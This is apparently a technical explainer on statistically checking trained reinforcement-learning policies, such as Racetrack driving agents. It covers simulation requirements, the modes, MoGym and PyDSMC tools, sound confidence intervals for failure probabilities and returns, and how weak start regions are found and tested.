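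In a driving task based on Racetrack, the policy reached the goal in 84% of episodes and hit a wall in 8%, so its failure rate was 8% if the property checked was avoiding walls, or 16% if it was reaching the goal.

### Resets, independent runs and a frozen policy

The simulator must be able to start in a chosen state, including the parts a viewer cannot see, such as velocity. This is easy with a formal model, because the model lists every variable in a state. It is harder with a physical robot, because a person can put it back in the same place but not with exactly the same speed, battery charge and wheel position.

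The runs also have to be independent, so each one needs fresh random numbers and nothing may carry over from the run before. Budde and colleagues explain that running simulations in parallel can bias the results towards runs that finish early. Suppose 100 simulators start together, about a tenth of the drives crash after 5 steps, and the rest reach the goal after 50. The first ten results will be almost all crashes, and an evaluator who stopped there would put the crash probability near 100%. To prevent this, modes sets the order in which it will process results before they arrive. *Evaluation Helper*, part of the documentation of the popular training library Stable-Baselines3, describes a simpler fix, dividing the episodes among the parallel simulators in advance.

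Finally, the policy must stay the same throughout the evaluation, so the evaluator has to switch off learning and exploration. Preprocessing can also change the policy, even when the network's weights are fixed. Many training programs rescale observations by a running average. If that average keeps updating between runs, the network receives different inputs for the same state and may act differently in run 5,000 than in run 1.

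### Random policies, memory and images

Unlike the Racetrack networks, many trained policies choose their actions at random. This causes no difficulty in principle, since the policy's randomness simply joins that of the environment:

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

MASA's *Model Checking* describes this operation as collapsing the MDP into a Markov chain. The only change to the simulation loop is that step 4 draws an action from the policy's probabilities.

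Developers often evaluate a stochastic policy by always taking its most likely action, and both Stable-Baselines3 and PyDSMC have a setting for this. But this tests a different policy from the one that samples its actions. Suppose a policy drives along a wall for 20 steps, and at each step picks the safe action with probability 0.95 and otherwise steers into the wall. It crashes in 64% of runs if it samples its actions, but never crashes if it always takes the most likely one. The evaluator should use whichever version will run after deployment.

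A policy with memory may act differently in the same state depending on what came before. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, call such policies stateful and note that they typically use recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. The 2022 definition covers these policies by treating each history of visited states as a single state of the induced chain. For a recurrent network, a state of the chain only needs to combine the model's current state with the contents of the network's memory.

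If a policy has memory, the start state has to include it. An evaluator who puts a moving car in the middle of the track with an empty memory may be testing a situation that never occurs in use. For example, a policy that estimates the car's speed by comparing successive positions cannot do so on its first move. To get a realistic memory, the evaluator can run the policy until the car reaches the chosen state and save the memory at that point.

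Networks that work from camera images need an extra function $f$ that turns each state into an image, so the action becomes $\pi(f(s))$. Racetrack already has a simple function like this, which calculates the distances to the walls from the car's position and the map. In 2022, Gros and colleagues left images to future work. An image may not show the full state, so the policy will choose the same action in two states that produce the same image, even if one is much more dangerous. The simulation still produces a valid estimate, because the simulator tracks the full state. But the estimate holds only for the images the simulator produces, and a real camera in rain or low sun may produce very different ones.

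### modes, MoGym and PyDSMC

The three main tools for DSMC differ mostly in the kind of environment they accept.

| | modes with the DSMC extension | MoGym | PyDSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Formal model, such as a JANI file | JANI file | Any simulator with the Gymnasium interface |
| Policy | Neural network loaded from a file of weights | PyTorch network or any Python function | Any agent that turns observations into actions |
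| Start state | The initial state in the model | The initial state in the model | Wherever the simulator's reset puts the agent |

JANI describes a system as a network of automata, which are small state machines that can take steps together. The Racetrack model has two automata. One stores the car's position and velocity, and the other follows the car's path and signals whether the move was valid, hit a wall or reached the goal. The map is a table of constants, so a new track needs only a new table. Several other model checkers read JANI, so an evaluator can compare the trained policy with the best possible policy on the same model.

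For the original DSMC work, Gros and colleagues added an option for modes to call an external procedure to choose each action. Most programs for training networks use Python, but modes is written in C#, so they exported the weights to a file and wrote their own code to evaluate the network instead of connecting modes to a Python program. Evaluating a network takes far less work than training one.

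MoGym, a toolbox from 2022, uses a single JANI model for both training and checking. The network controls one automaton in the model. During training, an invalid action carries a default penalty of 100 points, the same as a dead end, so training discourages stalling. By default, the network receives only the variables that all the automata share, so it may have to choose actions without the full state. MoGym was awkward to install because it relied on a modified version of modes that was not part of the official release.

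The main obstacle to using modes or MoGym is that someone has to write a formal model. Mazouni and colleagues named this as a limitation of DSMC in their 2023 review. Most popular reinforcement learning test environments, including video games and simulated robots, exist only as program code. PyDSMC removed the requirement for a formal model in 2025. The user supplies a function that turns a finished episode into a number, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. PyDSMC then runs episodes until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the time is up. Its tests included the Atari game Breakout and four simulated robots.

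The Racetrack maps separate results by start state, but a standard PyDSMC evaluation combines them. Gros and colleagues give an example in the documentation for version 0.3.9, from July 2026. The user creates copies of the simulator with a random seed and a step limit, then starts the evaluation by passing in the agent and limits on time and episodes. The example has no setting for the start state. Each episode begins wherever the simulator's reset puts it, so each property gets one estimate for the whole start distribution. For policy B from the previous section, that estimate would be about 5% and would not show its five bad start states.

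Evaluators who want to find weak regions therefore have to control the reset themselves. Gymnasium's reset function accepts options, but their effect depends on the environment. If an environment lets the user set the start state through these options, a wrapper (a short piece of code around the simulator) can request the same state at every reset. PyDSMC accepts wrappers, so the evaluator can run it once for each start state. If the environment has no such option, someone has to change the simulator's code.

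Reusing a random seed to restore the start state is unsafe because the seed usually also determines the random events that follow, such as slips on the road. If every run were reset with the same seed, 1,000 runs of a deterministic policy would be identical. Gymnasium advises users to set the seed only once, right after creating the environment.

Another method is to record the start state of each ordinary episode and group the results by start state afterwards. This works for common start states, but a state with a start probability of 0.1% begins only about ten of 10,000 episodes, and a state with a start probability of zero begins none.

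## How sure an estimated failure probability is

In the 2022 Racetrack experiments, Gros and colleagues asked for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. Written as a formula, this requires

$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p| > \varepsilon\right) < \kappa, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01,\quad \kappa = 0.05,$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate. The true value is a fixed number, and chance enters only through the runs. If many evaluators repeated the whole procedure, fewer than 5% of them would get an estimate more than 0.01 away from $p$. None of them could tell from their own result whether they were among the unlucky ones.

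### How many runs are enough

One way to find a sufficient number of runs uses only two facts: the runs are independent, and each has the result 0 or 1. Let $X_i$ be 1 if run $i$ fails. For any $\lambda > 0$, applying Markov's inequality to $e^{\lambda n(\hat p - p)}$ gives

$$\Pr(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\, e^{\lambda (X_i - p)} \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon + n\lambda^2/8}.$$

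The last step uses a lemma of the statistician Wassily Hoeffding about variables confined to an interval of length 1. The bound is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Underestimates obey the same bound, so the chance of an error in either direction is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This is no more than $\kappa$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\kappa)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

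For the Racetrack settings, $\ln 40 \approx 3.689$ divided by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. The formula behind this calculation is called Hoeffding's inequality or, for probabilities, the Okamoto bound. Halving the error to 0.005 raises the number of runs to 73,778, while going from 95% to 99% confidence raises it only to 26,492.

The Okamoto bound asks for more runs than necessary. A method from 1934, the Clopper-Pearson interval, works directly with the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each possible number of failures. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, describe it as an inversion of the problem. Given $k$ failures in $n$ runs, one looks for the failure probabilities that would make such a count barely plausible. With $K$ as the random number of failures, the upper limit $p_U$ and lower limit $p_L$ solve

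$$\Pr(K \le k \mid p_U) = \frac{\kappa}{2}, \qquad \Pr(K \ge k \mid p_L) = \frac{\kappa}{2}.$$

For 3,200 failures in 20,000 runs, the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 0.155 to 0.165, while the Okamoto bound gives 0.150 to 0.170. Meggendorfer and his co-authors also proved that the Clopper-Pearson interval is widest when half the runs fail, so an evaluator can work out in advance how many runs will be enough in the worst case. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues give that number as 9,701, a little over half the 18,445 runs that the Okamoto bound requires.

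Most textbooks teach the normal interval instead:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

with $z \approx 1.96$ for 95% confidence. It assumes that the estimates follow a bell curve, which is approximately true when there are many runs and plenty of both failures and successes. For 3,200 failures in 20,000 runs it agrees with Clopper-Pearson to three decimal places. It breaks down when failures are few, as they should be for a good policy.

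### When no run fails

If all 1,000 runs succeed, then $\hat p = 0$, the square root is zero, and the normal interval shrinks to the single point 0. Taken literally, it rules out any chance of failure. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for a clean record solves $(1-p_U)^n = \kappa/2$, so

$$p_U = 1 - 0.025^{1/1000} \approx 0.0037.$$

A policy that fails once in 270 drives could therefore still have produced those 1,000 runs without a failure. The Okamoto bound is also sound here, but its upper limit of 0.043 is much less useful.

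The normal 95% interval can miss the true failure probability much more often than 5% of the time. If a policy's true failure probability is 0.001, the chance that 1,000 runs contain no failures is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. The interval is then the single point 0, so it misses the true value at least about 37% of the time.

Often the evaluator only wants to show that the failure probability is below some limit. The whole 5% can then go to the upper side. To put the failure probability below 1% with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough clean runs that a policy failing 1% of the time would rarely produce them:

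$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1 .$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's failure probability is below 1% takes 299 independent runs without a failure. For a limit of 0.1%, it takes 2,995. After $n$ runs without a failure, the upper limit is approximately $3/n$. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs for the 1% limit.

PyDSMC's published results include a zero-width interval of this kind. For the grid task with moving obstacles, Gros and colleagues report a collision probability of 0.0 with a normal interval of [0.0; 0.0]. They list the property as converged at 1,000 runs, which is when the interval first met the target width. However, the evaluation covered several properties at once and continued until the slowest had converged, at 249,000 runs. The collision interval almost certainly uses all of those runs, because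 the interval reported for episode length is as wide as expected from about that many.

The standard deviation of the collision results also rounds to zero at two decimals, so there were at most six collisions in the 249,000 runs. Even with six, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit would be about 0.00005, so this policy collides very rarely. But an evaluator who had checked only collisions and let the tool stop at convergence would probably have seen the same [0.0; 0.0] after 1,000 runs, and the upper limit would then have been about 70 times as high.

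### Which tools keep their promise

A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true value over many repetitions. Budde and colleagues call a method sound only if its coverage is at least the claimed confidence for every possible true value. The normal interval and several related intervals reach 95% coverage only on average over true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. For a policy that seldom fails, good coverage at a failure probability of 0.4 does not make up for poor coverage at 0.001.

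Budde and colleagues looked up the default methods in 11 statistical model checkers. Eight could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, and five of these used a sound method, though three used the wasteful Okamoto bound. Ten could run until they reached a required error, but only two did so soundly. PRISM used intervals based on Student's t-distribution in both settings. These intervals are unsound, as normal intervals are, and the two differ little when there are many runs.

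To find out how much this matters in practice, they took 44 pairs of model and property from a standard benchmark collection, all about expected rewards. For each pair they calculated 5,000 intervals at 95% confidence. The normal interval, calculated from 1,000 runs each time, contained the true value 94.6% of the time on average and 90.8% for the worst pair. On most of these models, then, it missed the true value only slightly more often than the intended 5%.

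The Chow-Robbins method did much worse. It recalculates a normal interval after every run and stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. On one model, only 72.3% of its intervals contained the true value. A chance streak of similar results narrows the interval and ends the evaluation before the estimate is reliable.

Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson for probabilities, whether the evaluator fixes the number of runs or the error. In 2024, Meggendorfer and his co-authors listed the Wilson interval with continuity correction, a refinement of the normal interval, among the methods with guaranteed coverage. They later joined Budde in classifying it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels when the true probability is near 0 or 1. The developers of modes have since changed its default from that interval to Clopper-Pearson.

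### Absolute and relative error

An absolute error of 0.01 is small next to a failure probability of 0.16 but too large to distinguish 0.001 from 0.005. A relative error instead limits the deviation to a percentage of the true value. At 5% relative error and 95% confidence, estimating a failure probability of 0.16 takes roughly 8,000 runs and estimating one of 0.001 takes about 1.5 million, which is one reason rare failures take a lot of computation to measure.

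By default, PyDSMC uses a target relative error of 5% and the standard, unsound statistical methods, but the user can request sound ones. It then selects a method based on the quantity being estimated and what the user has fixed.

| Quantity | Default | Sound, number of runs fixed | Sound, absolute error fixed | Sound, relative error fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Normal or Chow-Robbins | Clopper-Pearson | Clopper-Pearson | EBStop |
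| Return within known bounds | Student's t | Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz | Hoeffding | EBStop |
| Return without known bounds | Student's t | None | None | None |

EBStop decides after every run whether to continue, using the variance observed so far, and its guarantee allows for this repeated checking.

A relative error target doesn't work for a policy that never fails. PyDSMC accepts an interval from $\ell$ to $u$ once $u - \ell \le \varepsilon(\ell + u)$. After runs with no failures, the normal interval has zero width and meets this condition at the first check. A sound interval has $\ell = 0$ and $u > 0$, so the condition becomes $u \le \varepsilon u$, which stays false however many more failure-free runs follow. An evaluator who hopes to see no failures should therefore set an absolute error and choose a sound method.

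### Intervals for returns

A return can take many values, so the binomial distribution no longer applies. If every return lies between $a$ and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality still holds with the error measured against that range:

$$n \ge \frac{(b-a)^2 \ln(2/\kappa)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a crash penalty of 50 and a goal reward of 100, Racetrack returns lie between −50 and 100. Estimating their mean to within one point takes 41,500 runs.

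The number of runs needed grows with the square of the range of possible returns, so a loose bound on the return can greatly increase it. If no step earns more than $r_{\max}$ and rewards are never negative, the discounted return is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. For a task that gives a single reward of 100 at the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99, this formula gives an upper bound of 10,000, although no episode can earn more than 100. Estimating the expected return to within one point takes 18,445 runs with a bound of 100, but 184 million with a bound of 10,000.

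The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) makes better use of the same runs. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the return is at most $x$, and let $\hat F(x)$ be the share of observed returns that are at most $x$. With probability at least $1-\kappa$, the two curves are nowhere further apart than

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\kappa)}{2n}} .$$

Replacing the best fraction $\Delta$ of the observed returns with the lower bound $a$ gives the lowest plausible mean, and replacing the worst fraction $\Delta$ with the upper bound $b$ gives the highest. The resulting interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and can be as little as half as wide.

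Gros and colleagues used DKW for the Atari game Breakout, with 10,000 games and possible scores from 0 to 864. The mean score was 25.81, and the interval ran from 24.84 to 37.54. Here $\Delta$ is about 0.0136, and the upper end comes from supposing that 1.36% of games could score the full 864, which adds 11.7 points to the mean. Hoeffding's interval would have had the same upper end but a lower end of about 14. The lopsided DKW interval fits the data, since 10,000 games cannot rule out a small share with very high scores.

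Without an upper bound on the return, no method can guarantee an upper limit for the mean, because an extremely rare return could be large enough to dominate it. Budde and colleagues built a small model in which one path in 1,000 supplies the high reward that determines the mean. With 500 runs, the normal interval contained the true mean only 39% of the time, because the chance of never seeing that path is $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$. If rewards cannot be negative, DKW still provides a sound lower limit. For an upper limit, the evaluator can cap episode length, which bounds the return by the number of steps times the largest reward per step, though this bound may be very loose.

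A wrong bound is worse than a loose one because it voids the guarantee. In the PyDSMC tests, Gros and colleagues give −100 and 150 as the bounds on the undiscounted return for the driving task based on Racetrack. But subgoals can earn 100 in total and the finish line another 150, so a good drive earns 250. The reported mean is 208.79, and its interval runs from 203.56 to 214.0, entirely above the stated maximum. If the evaluation used those bounds, the method was not sound for this row, although the table labels it so. The estimate is probably fine, since an interval based on the normal distribution would be only about a quarter as wide for the same runs. The mistake was visible because most drives exceeded the upper bound, but it might have gone unnoticed if only one drive in 10,000 had.

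### Quantiles and the worst episodes

DKW bounds the whole distribution of returns, so it can give intervals for more than the mean. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, used it to calculate intervals for quantiles and CVaR, and added both to the statistical model checker modes. They knew of no earlier statistical model checker that could estimate anything but means. The stated confidence applies to all these intervals together, because they are all correct whenever the band around $\hat F$ contains the true distribution.

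A confidence interval for a quantile needs no bound on the returns. An interval for the CVaR of the worst tenth needs only a lower bound, because this CVaR is the average of the lowest 10% of returns. In one benchmark with 1,000 runs, Budde and colleagues could give only a lower limit for the mean reward, 11.82, but for the average of the lowest 30% of rewards they obtained a lower limit of 7.28 and an upper limit of 9.21.

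Estimating the average return of the worst episodes precisely takes many runs. For policies B and C, which return −50 in 5% of episodes and 100 in the rest, the worst tenth averages 25. If exactly 5% of the sampled runs fail, the DKW interval for that average extends from about −39 to 89 after 1,000 runs ($\Delta = 0.043$) and from 10 to 40 after 18,445 runs ($\Delta = 0.01$). For the worst 1% of episodes, 18,445 runs would still give no lower limit above −50, because $\Delta$ is as large as the fraction of episodes being averaged.

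Some quantile intervals never narrow. The 5% quantile is the smallest return that at least 5% of episodes stay at or below. For B and C it is −50, but it would jump to 100 if the failure probability were slightly below 5%. No finite number of runs can show which side of 5% the true probability is on, so a sound interval has to include both −50 and 100.

### Looking at the results early

All the intervals above, apart from EBStop's, assume that the evaluator settles the number of runs without looking at the results. Suppose an evaluator plans to accept a policy after 299 clean runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 runs, the number for a test that tolerates one failure. Either test alone would accept a policy with a failure probability of exactly 1% at most 5% of the time. Used one after the other, they accept it 7.6% of the time:

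$$0.99^{299} + 299 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{298} \times 0.99^{174} \approx 0.076 .$$

Further extensions would raise this figure again. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that, for a broad class of intervals including Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding, some true probabilities are certain to fall outside the interval at some point if the evaluator keeps adding runs and rechecking it. They found intervals used this way in most earlier work on SMC for MDPs with unknown transition probabilities, which invalidates the published proofs of correctness.

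Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids the problem. Another solution is to divide the permitted error $\kappa$ among the looks, for example $\kappa/2$ for the first, $\kappa/4$ for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds $\kappa$. The intervals then hold at every planned look, but each is wider than it would be if there were only one look.

A confidence sequence allows a look after every run. It is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ with

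$$\Pr\left(p \in C_n \text{ for all } n\right) \ge 1-\kappa .$$

One construction in Kueffner and colleagues' paper works like a bet against each candidate value $q$ for the failure probability. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and forecasts each run's result from the earlier runs. After each run, the stake is multiplied by the probability the forecast gave to the actual result, divided by that result's probability under $q$. If $q$ is the true value, the expected stake stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake ever reaches $1/\kappa$ is at most $\kappa$. At 95% confidence ($\kappa = 0.05$), the evaluator can therefore discard every $q$ against which the stake has grown beyond 20.

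If the bettor begins with no preference among failure probabilities, the stake after $n$ clean runs is

$$M_n(q) = \frac{1}{(n+1)(1-q)^n}.$$

After 1,000 clean runs, this exceeds 20 for every $q$ above about 0.0099. The fixed-size Clopper-Pearson limit was 0.0037, so the freedom to stop at any time makes the upper limit nearly three times as high. Bounding the failure probability below 1% takes 984 clean runs instead of 299. In return, an evaluator who sees a failure on run 250 can continue testing.

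Kueffner and colleagues report that their full method needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. That comparison is for a harder problem, learning an MDP's transition probabilities while looking for the best policy. The reduction does not apply to checking one finished policy, where a well-planned fixed number of runs is already efficient.

### Errors outside the interval

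The interval accounts only for error from the limited number of runs. It estimates the probability $p$ for the simulated Markov chain, which depends on the simulator's physics, the evaluator's start states and the chosen property. In the two-move Racetrack example, the crash probability was $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. If accelerations failed 30% of the time on the real road instead of 20%, it would be $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. An evaluator with 20,000 simulated runs would report an interval of about 0.155 to 0.165. A million runs would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered near 0.16 instead of 0.21.

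A change in the start distribution can also invalidate an estimated failure probability. With 20,000 runs, an evaluator could estimate policy B's 5% failure probability to within about 0.3 percentage points, but the estimate holds only while 5% of episodes begin in the policy's five bad start states.

The evaluator also cannot tell from the interval whether they picked the wrong property, such as avoiding collisions for the grid policy that often stood still. They can use the same runs to estimate the probability of reaching the goal, without running more simulations. Computing each interval at 97.5% confidence gives at least 95% confidence that both are right. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) split the permitted error this way in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, where they estimate several properties of a policy at once. The correction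 matters far more when an evaluator tests hundreds of regions.

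## What counts as a weak region, and how it is found

Most tasks have far too many start states for an evaluator to test them one by one. The usual solution is to divide them into regions, estimate a failure probability for each region and look for the high ones. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* defines the division formally. Let $I$ be the set of states in which an episode can begin, meaning those with $\mu(s) > 0$. The regions $J_1, \dots, J_k$ form a partition of $I$ if none is empty, no two overlap, and together they cover $I$:

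$$J_1 \cup J_2 \cup \dots \cup J_k = I, \qquad J_i \cap J_j = \emptyset \ \text{ for } i \ne j .$$

In Racetrack, if every episode begins at rest, each region is one map cell with a single start state. The same study also used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent walks to a goal, and included six obstacles that move at random. Each cell is again a region, but it has a start state for every combination of agent direction and obstacle arrangement. If the obstacles can stand on any of 50 free cells, one region contains $4 \times \binom{50}{6}$, or about 64 million, start states.

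A region is weak if its failure probability exceeds a threshold $t$ that the evaluator sets in advance. The evaluator can only estimate this probability, so the verdict can be weak, not weak, or undecided. If $t = 0.1$ and the estimate is off by at most 0.01, a region with an estimate of 0.12 is weak, one with 0.08 is not, and one with 0.105 is undecided.

### One representative or many draws

The simplest way to score a region is to pick one representative state from it and run the policy from there many times. Alternatively, the evaluator can draw a new start state from the region for every run, in proportion to $\mu$. This estimates the region's average failure probability,

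$$p_{\mathrm{fail}}(J_i) = \frac{1}{\mu(J_i)} \sum_{s \in J_i} \mu(s)\, p_{\mathrm{fail}}(s),$$

where $\mu(J_i)$ is the total start probability of the region. The general method in *DSMC Evaluation Stages* uses representatives, and its designers acknowledge that the results are only as good as the states they pick. For Racetrack cells with a single start state the two scores are identical. For the MiniGrid maps, the researchers let the direction and the obstacles vary at random.

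The difference can be large. Suppose a policy always fails from 5% of a region's states and never from the rest. A randomly chosen representative will be one of the good states 95% of the time, and even 20,000 runs from it will then produce no failure. If the evaluator draws a new state each time, the chance that $n$ draws all land on good states is $0.95^n$, so

$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4 .$$

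With 59 runs, each from an independently drawn state, the evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the policy fails only half the time from the bad states, the evaluator needs 119 runs for the same chance.

A compromise, such as ten states with 1,000 runs from each, is more dangerous than it looks. The probability that all ten are good states is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. The evaluator then has 10,000 runs without a failure, and a Clopper-Pearson interval that treats them as independent draws from the region has an upper limit of about 0.04%, although the true value is 5%. For $m$ states and $r$ runs from each, the variance of the estimate is

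$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{m r},$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of the failure probability between states and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average variance between runs from the same state. Extra runs per state reduce only the second term. For a fixed total of $mr$ runs, a new state for every run gives the smallest variance, and it also makes the intervals from the previous section valid for the region.

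The region's score is still an average, so a policy with a score of 5% could behave like B or like C within the region. To tell which, the evaluator can run the policy repeatedly from the start states of a few failed runs.

Representatives can also distort how much a region matters. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* calculates each region's share of the start distribution from the start probability of its representative alone:

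$$\beta(J_i) = \frac{\mu(s_i)}{\sum_{j} \mu(s_j)} .$$

This is correct for Racetrack, where each region has one state and all states are equally likely. But if one region contains 99 of 100 equally likely start states and another contains the remaining one, the formula gives each region a share of one half. Adding up the start probabilities within each region gives the correct shares, 0.99 and 0.01.

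### How large a region should be

The larger a region is, the more failures it can hide. If the policy always fails on a patch that fills a fraction $f$ of a region and never fails elsewhere in it, the region's failure probability is $f$. With a threshold of 0.1 and blocks of 10 by 10 equally likely cells, a block would not count as weak if the car always crashed from nine of its cells and never from the others. If each cell were its own region, all nine would count as weak.

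When the total number of runs is fixed, dividing the states into smaller regions leaves fewer runs for each region, so the estimates of their failure rates are less precise. Suppose the evaluator can do a million runs in total and the policy fails in 5% of the runs from some region. With 100 regions, each gets 10,000 runs and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval extends from about 4.6% to 5.4%. With 10,000 regions, each gets 100 runs and the interval extends from about 1.6% to 11.3%.

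The size of the smallest patch worth finding is therefore a sensible initial region size. An evaluator can also start with large regions and split only some of them. By the earlier Markov bound, a region with a very low failure probability can contain only a very small patch where the policy is certain to fail, so it may not be worth splitting.

The shape of a region matters too. A square block that straddles a wall combines cells that are neighbours on the map but a long drive apart, and the policy may handle one side well and the other badly. In 2022, Gros and colleagues called the choice of partition an open question but suggested that partitioning by physical location might work in many applications. The 2023 study recommends this for machines that move through physical space.

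### The Racetrack heat maps

For the 2022 study, Gros and colleagues took the network with the highest return on each of three maps and estimated the probability that a car starting at rest in each cell would crash, with their usual error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. They then coloured the cells by this probability. On the smallest map, Barto-small, it was mostly below 0.1 but noticeably higher in the left turn just before the goal. On Barto-big and Ring, it was above 0.5 over significant parts of the map. Heat maps of goal probability, made in the same way, showed the local damage between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes.

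The crash probability generally rose with distance from the goal. Some of this rise is unavoidable, because a longer drive has more moves that can go wrong. If each move carried a 1% risk of crashing, a drive of 10 moves would crash 9.6% of the time and a drive of 50 moves 39.5% of the time. So the policy does not necessarily drive badly in a dark area far from the goal.

The colour also marks the cell where a drive began, not where it ended. A whole straight can look dangerous because every car that starts there later crashes in the same bend. To find the bend, an evaluator has to look at the runs. *TraceVis*, a viewer the DSMC group built for this purpose, draws complete runs over the track in three dimensions, from a chosen start configuration to the goal or the crash. It can also display goal and crash probabilities for the whole track or for selected starts.

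Testing only at velocity 0 leaves out nearly all the states in the model. Barto-big has at most 990 cells but millions of states, so the heat map covers fewer than one state in a thousand. States with other velocities affect the result only if the policy reaches them when driving from rest. On a heat map made this way, the cell (5, 5) from the two-move example could look safe, although a single slip there at velocity (1, 3) was fatal.

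If people can hand over control while the car is moving, the evaluator should also test moving starts. Allowing seven velocities along each axis, from −3 to 3, turns the 990 cells into 48,510 regions (990 × 49). The evaluator can instead keep the cells as regions and draw a random velocity for each run. This takes less computation, but each cell's score then averages over slow and fast starts.

### Hard regions and badly handled ones

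Some moving starts make a crash unavoidable. A car travelling at five cells per step needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 more cells to stop, even if every braking action takes effect. If it starts in a narrow dead-end street with fewer than ten free cells ahead, it will crash whatever the policy does, so the failure probability is 1 and training cannot reduce it.

To separate difficulty from bad driving, the evaluator needs to know how well the best possible policy would do. On the Barto-big map, Gros and colleagues stress-tested a network trained on a road where 20% of accelerations fail by running it on one where 50% fail. They then used the probabilistic model checker mcsta, from the same toolset as modes, to calculate the highest goal probability any policy could achieve on the more slippery road. Even the best policy could not always reach the goal. But the network matched it only near the goal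 line and fell well short elsewhere, so the extra slipperiness could not explain all the failures.

The test does not show why the network fell short. The network had never trained on such a slippery road, while the calculation finds the best policy for that road. The published comparison omits the optimum at 20%, so it does not show how much of the gap already existed under the training conditions. The network had also learned to maximise discounted return, which can favour a faster route with more crashes, so some gap in goal probability would probably remain even after perfect training.

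The name for this gap is regret. For a start state $s$ it is

$$\mathrm{Regret}^{\pi}(s) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}(s) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

the best value any policy can achieve from $s$ minus the value that $\pi$ achieves. If reaching the goal is all that matters, both values are goal probabilities. Ranking regions by regret can reverse the order that failure probability gives, as in this invented example:

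| Start cell | Best possible goal probability | Policy's goal probability | Failure probability | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far corner | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Easy bend | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The far corner is the greater concern when deciding where the car may be placed, because nearly half the drives from there fail. Further training should focus on the easy bend, however, since training can gain at most two percentage points in the corner. For this reason, Gros and colleagues later built regret into their retraining method.

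Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible value, which mcsta can find only if it has a complete model that is small enough to process. Without one, the evaluator can compare the policy with another good policy. If that policy reaches the goal from some state with probability 0.9 and the tested policy with probability 0.7, the regret there is at least 0.2. When both numbers come from simulation, their errors add up, so two estimates each accurate to 0.01 give a difference accurate to 0.02. In his bachelor's thesis, Scherer (2025) notes that researchers had so far demonstrated regret-based retraining only in discrete settings.

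### Testing many regions at once

A confidence of 95% applies to one estimate. If an evaluator tests 1,000 cells with $\kappa = 0.05$ for each, up to

$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 = 50$$

of the estimates can be expected to miss by more than the stated error. This holds whether or not the cells' results are independent.

The actual number of estimates that are off by more than 0.01 depends on the method. If every cell had a failure probability of one half, which is the worst case, about seven of the 1,000 estimates would be expected to miss with the Okamoto bound's 18,445 runs per cell, and close to 50 with Clopper-Pearson's 9,701. Clopper-Pearson needs fewer runs, but in the worst case it produces nearly as many misses as are permitted.

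A Bonferroni correction makes all the estimates hold together by splitting the permitted error, as with two properties earlier, into $\kappa/k$ for each of the $k$ cells. For 1,000 cells, the Hoeffding formula becomes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\kappa)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln 40{,}000}{0.0002} \approx 52{,}983$$

runs per cell instead of 18,445. Each estimate now has to meet a standard a thousand times as strict, but the number of runs does not even triple, because $k$ appears only inside the logarithm. An evaluator who cannot afford the extra runs can keep 18,445 per cell and accept an error of 0.017.

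Whether the correction is worth making depends on the claim. A few cells with the wrong colour matter little to a developer who wants a rough picture of where to train further, but a manufacturer who wants to state that no cell has a failure probability above 5% needs all the estimates to be right at once.

Even with valid intervals, the cell with the highest observed failure rate usually looks worse than it is, because picking the highest rate favors cells that had unlucky runs. Suppose all 1,000 cells have a true failure probability of 5% and the evaluator makes 200 independent runs from each. A typical cell will show about 10 failures, but the highest count on the map will most likely be around 21. The evaluator would then report a cell that fails 10.5% of the time, twice the true rate, even though the map has no weak cells.

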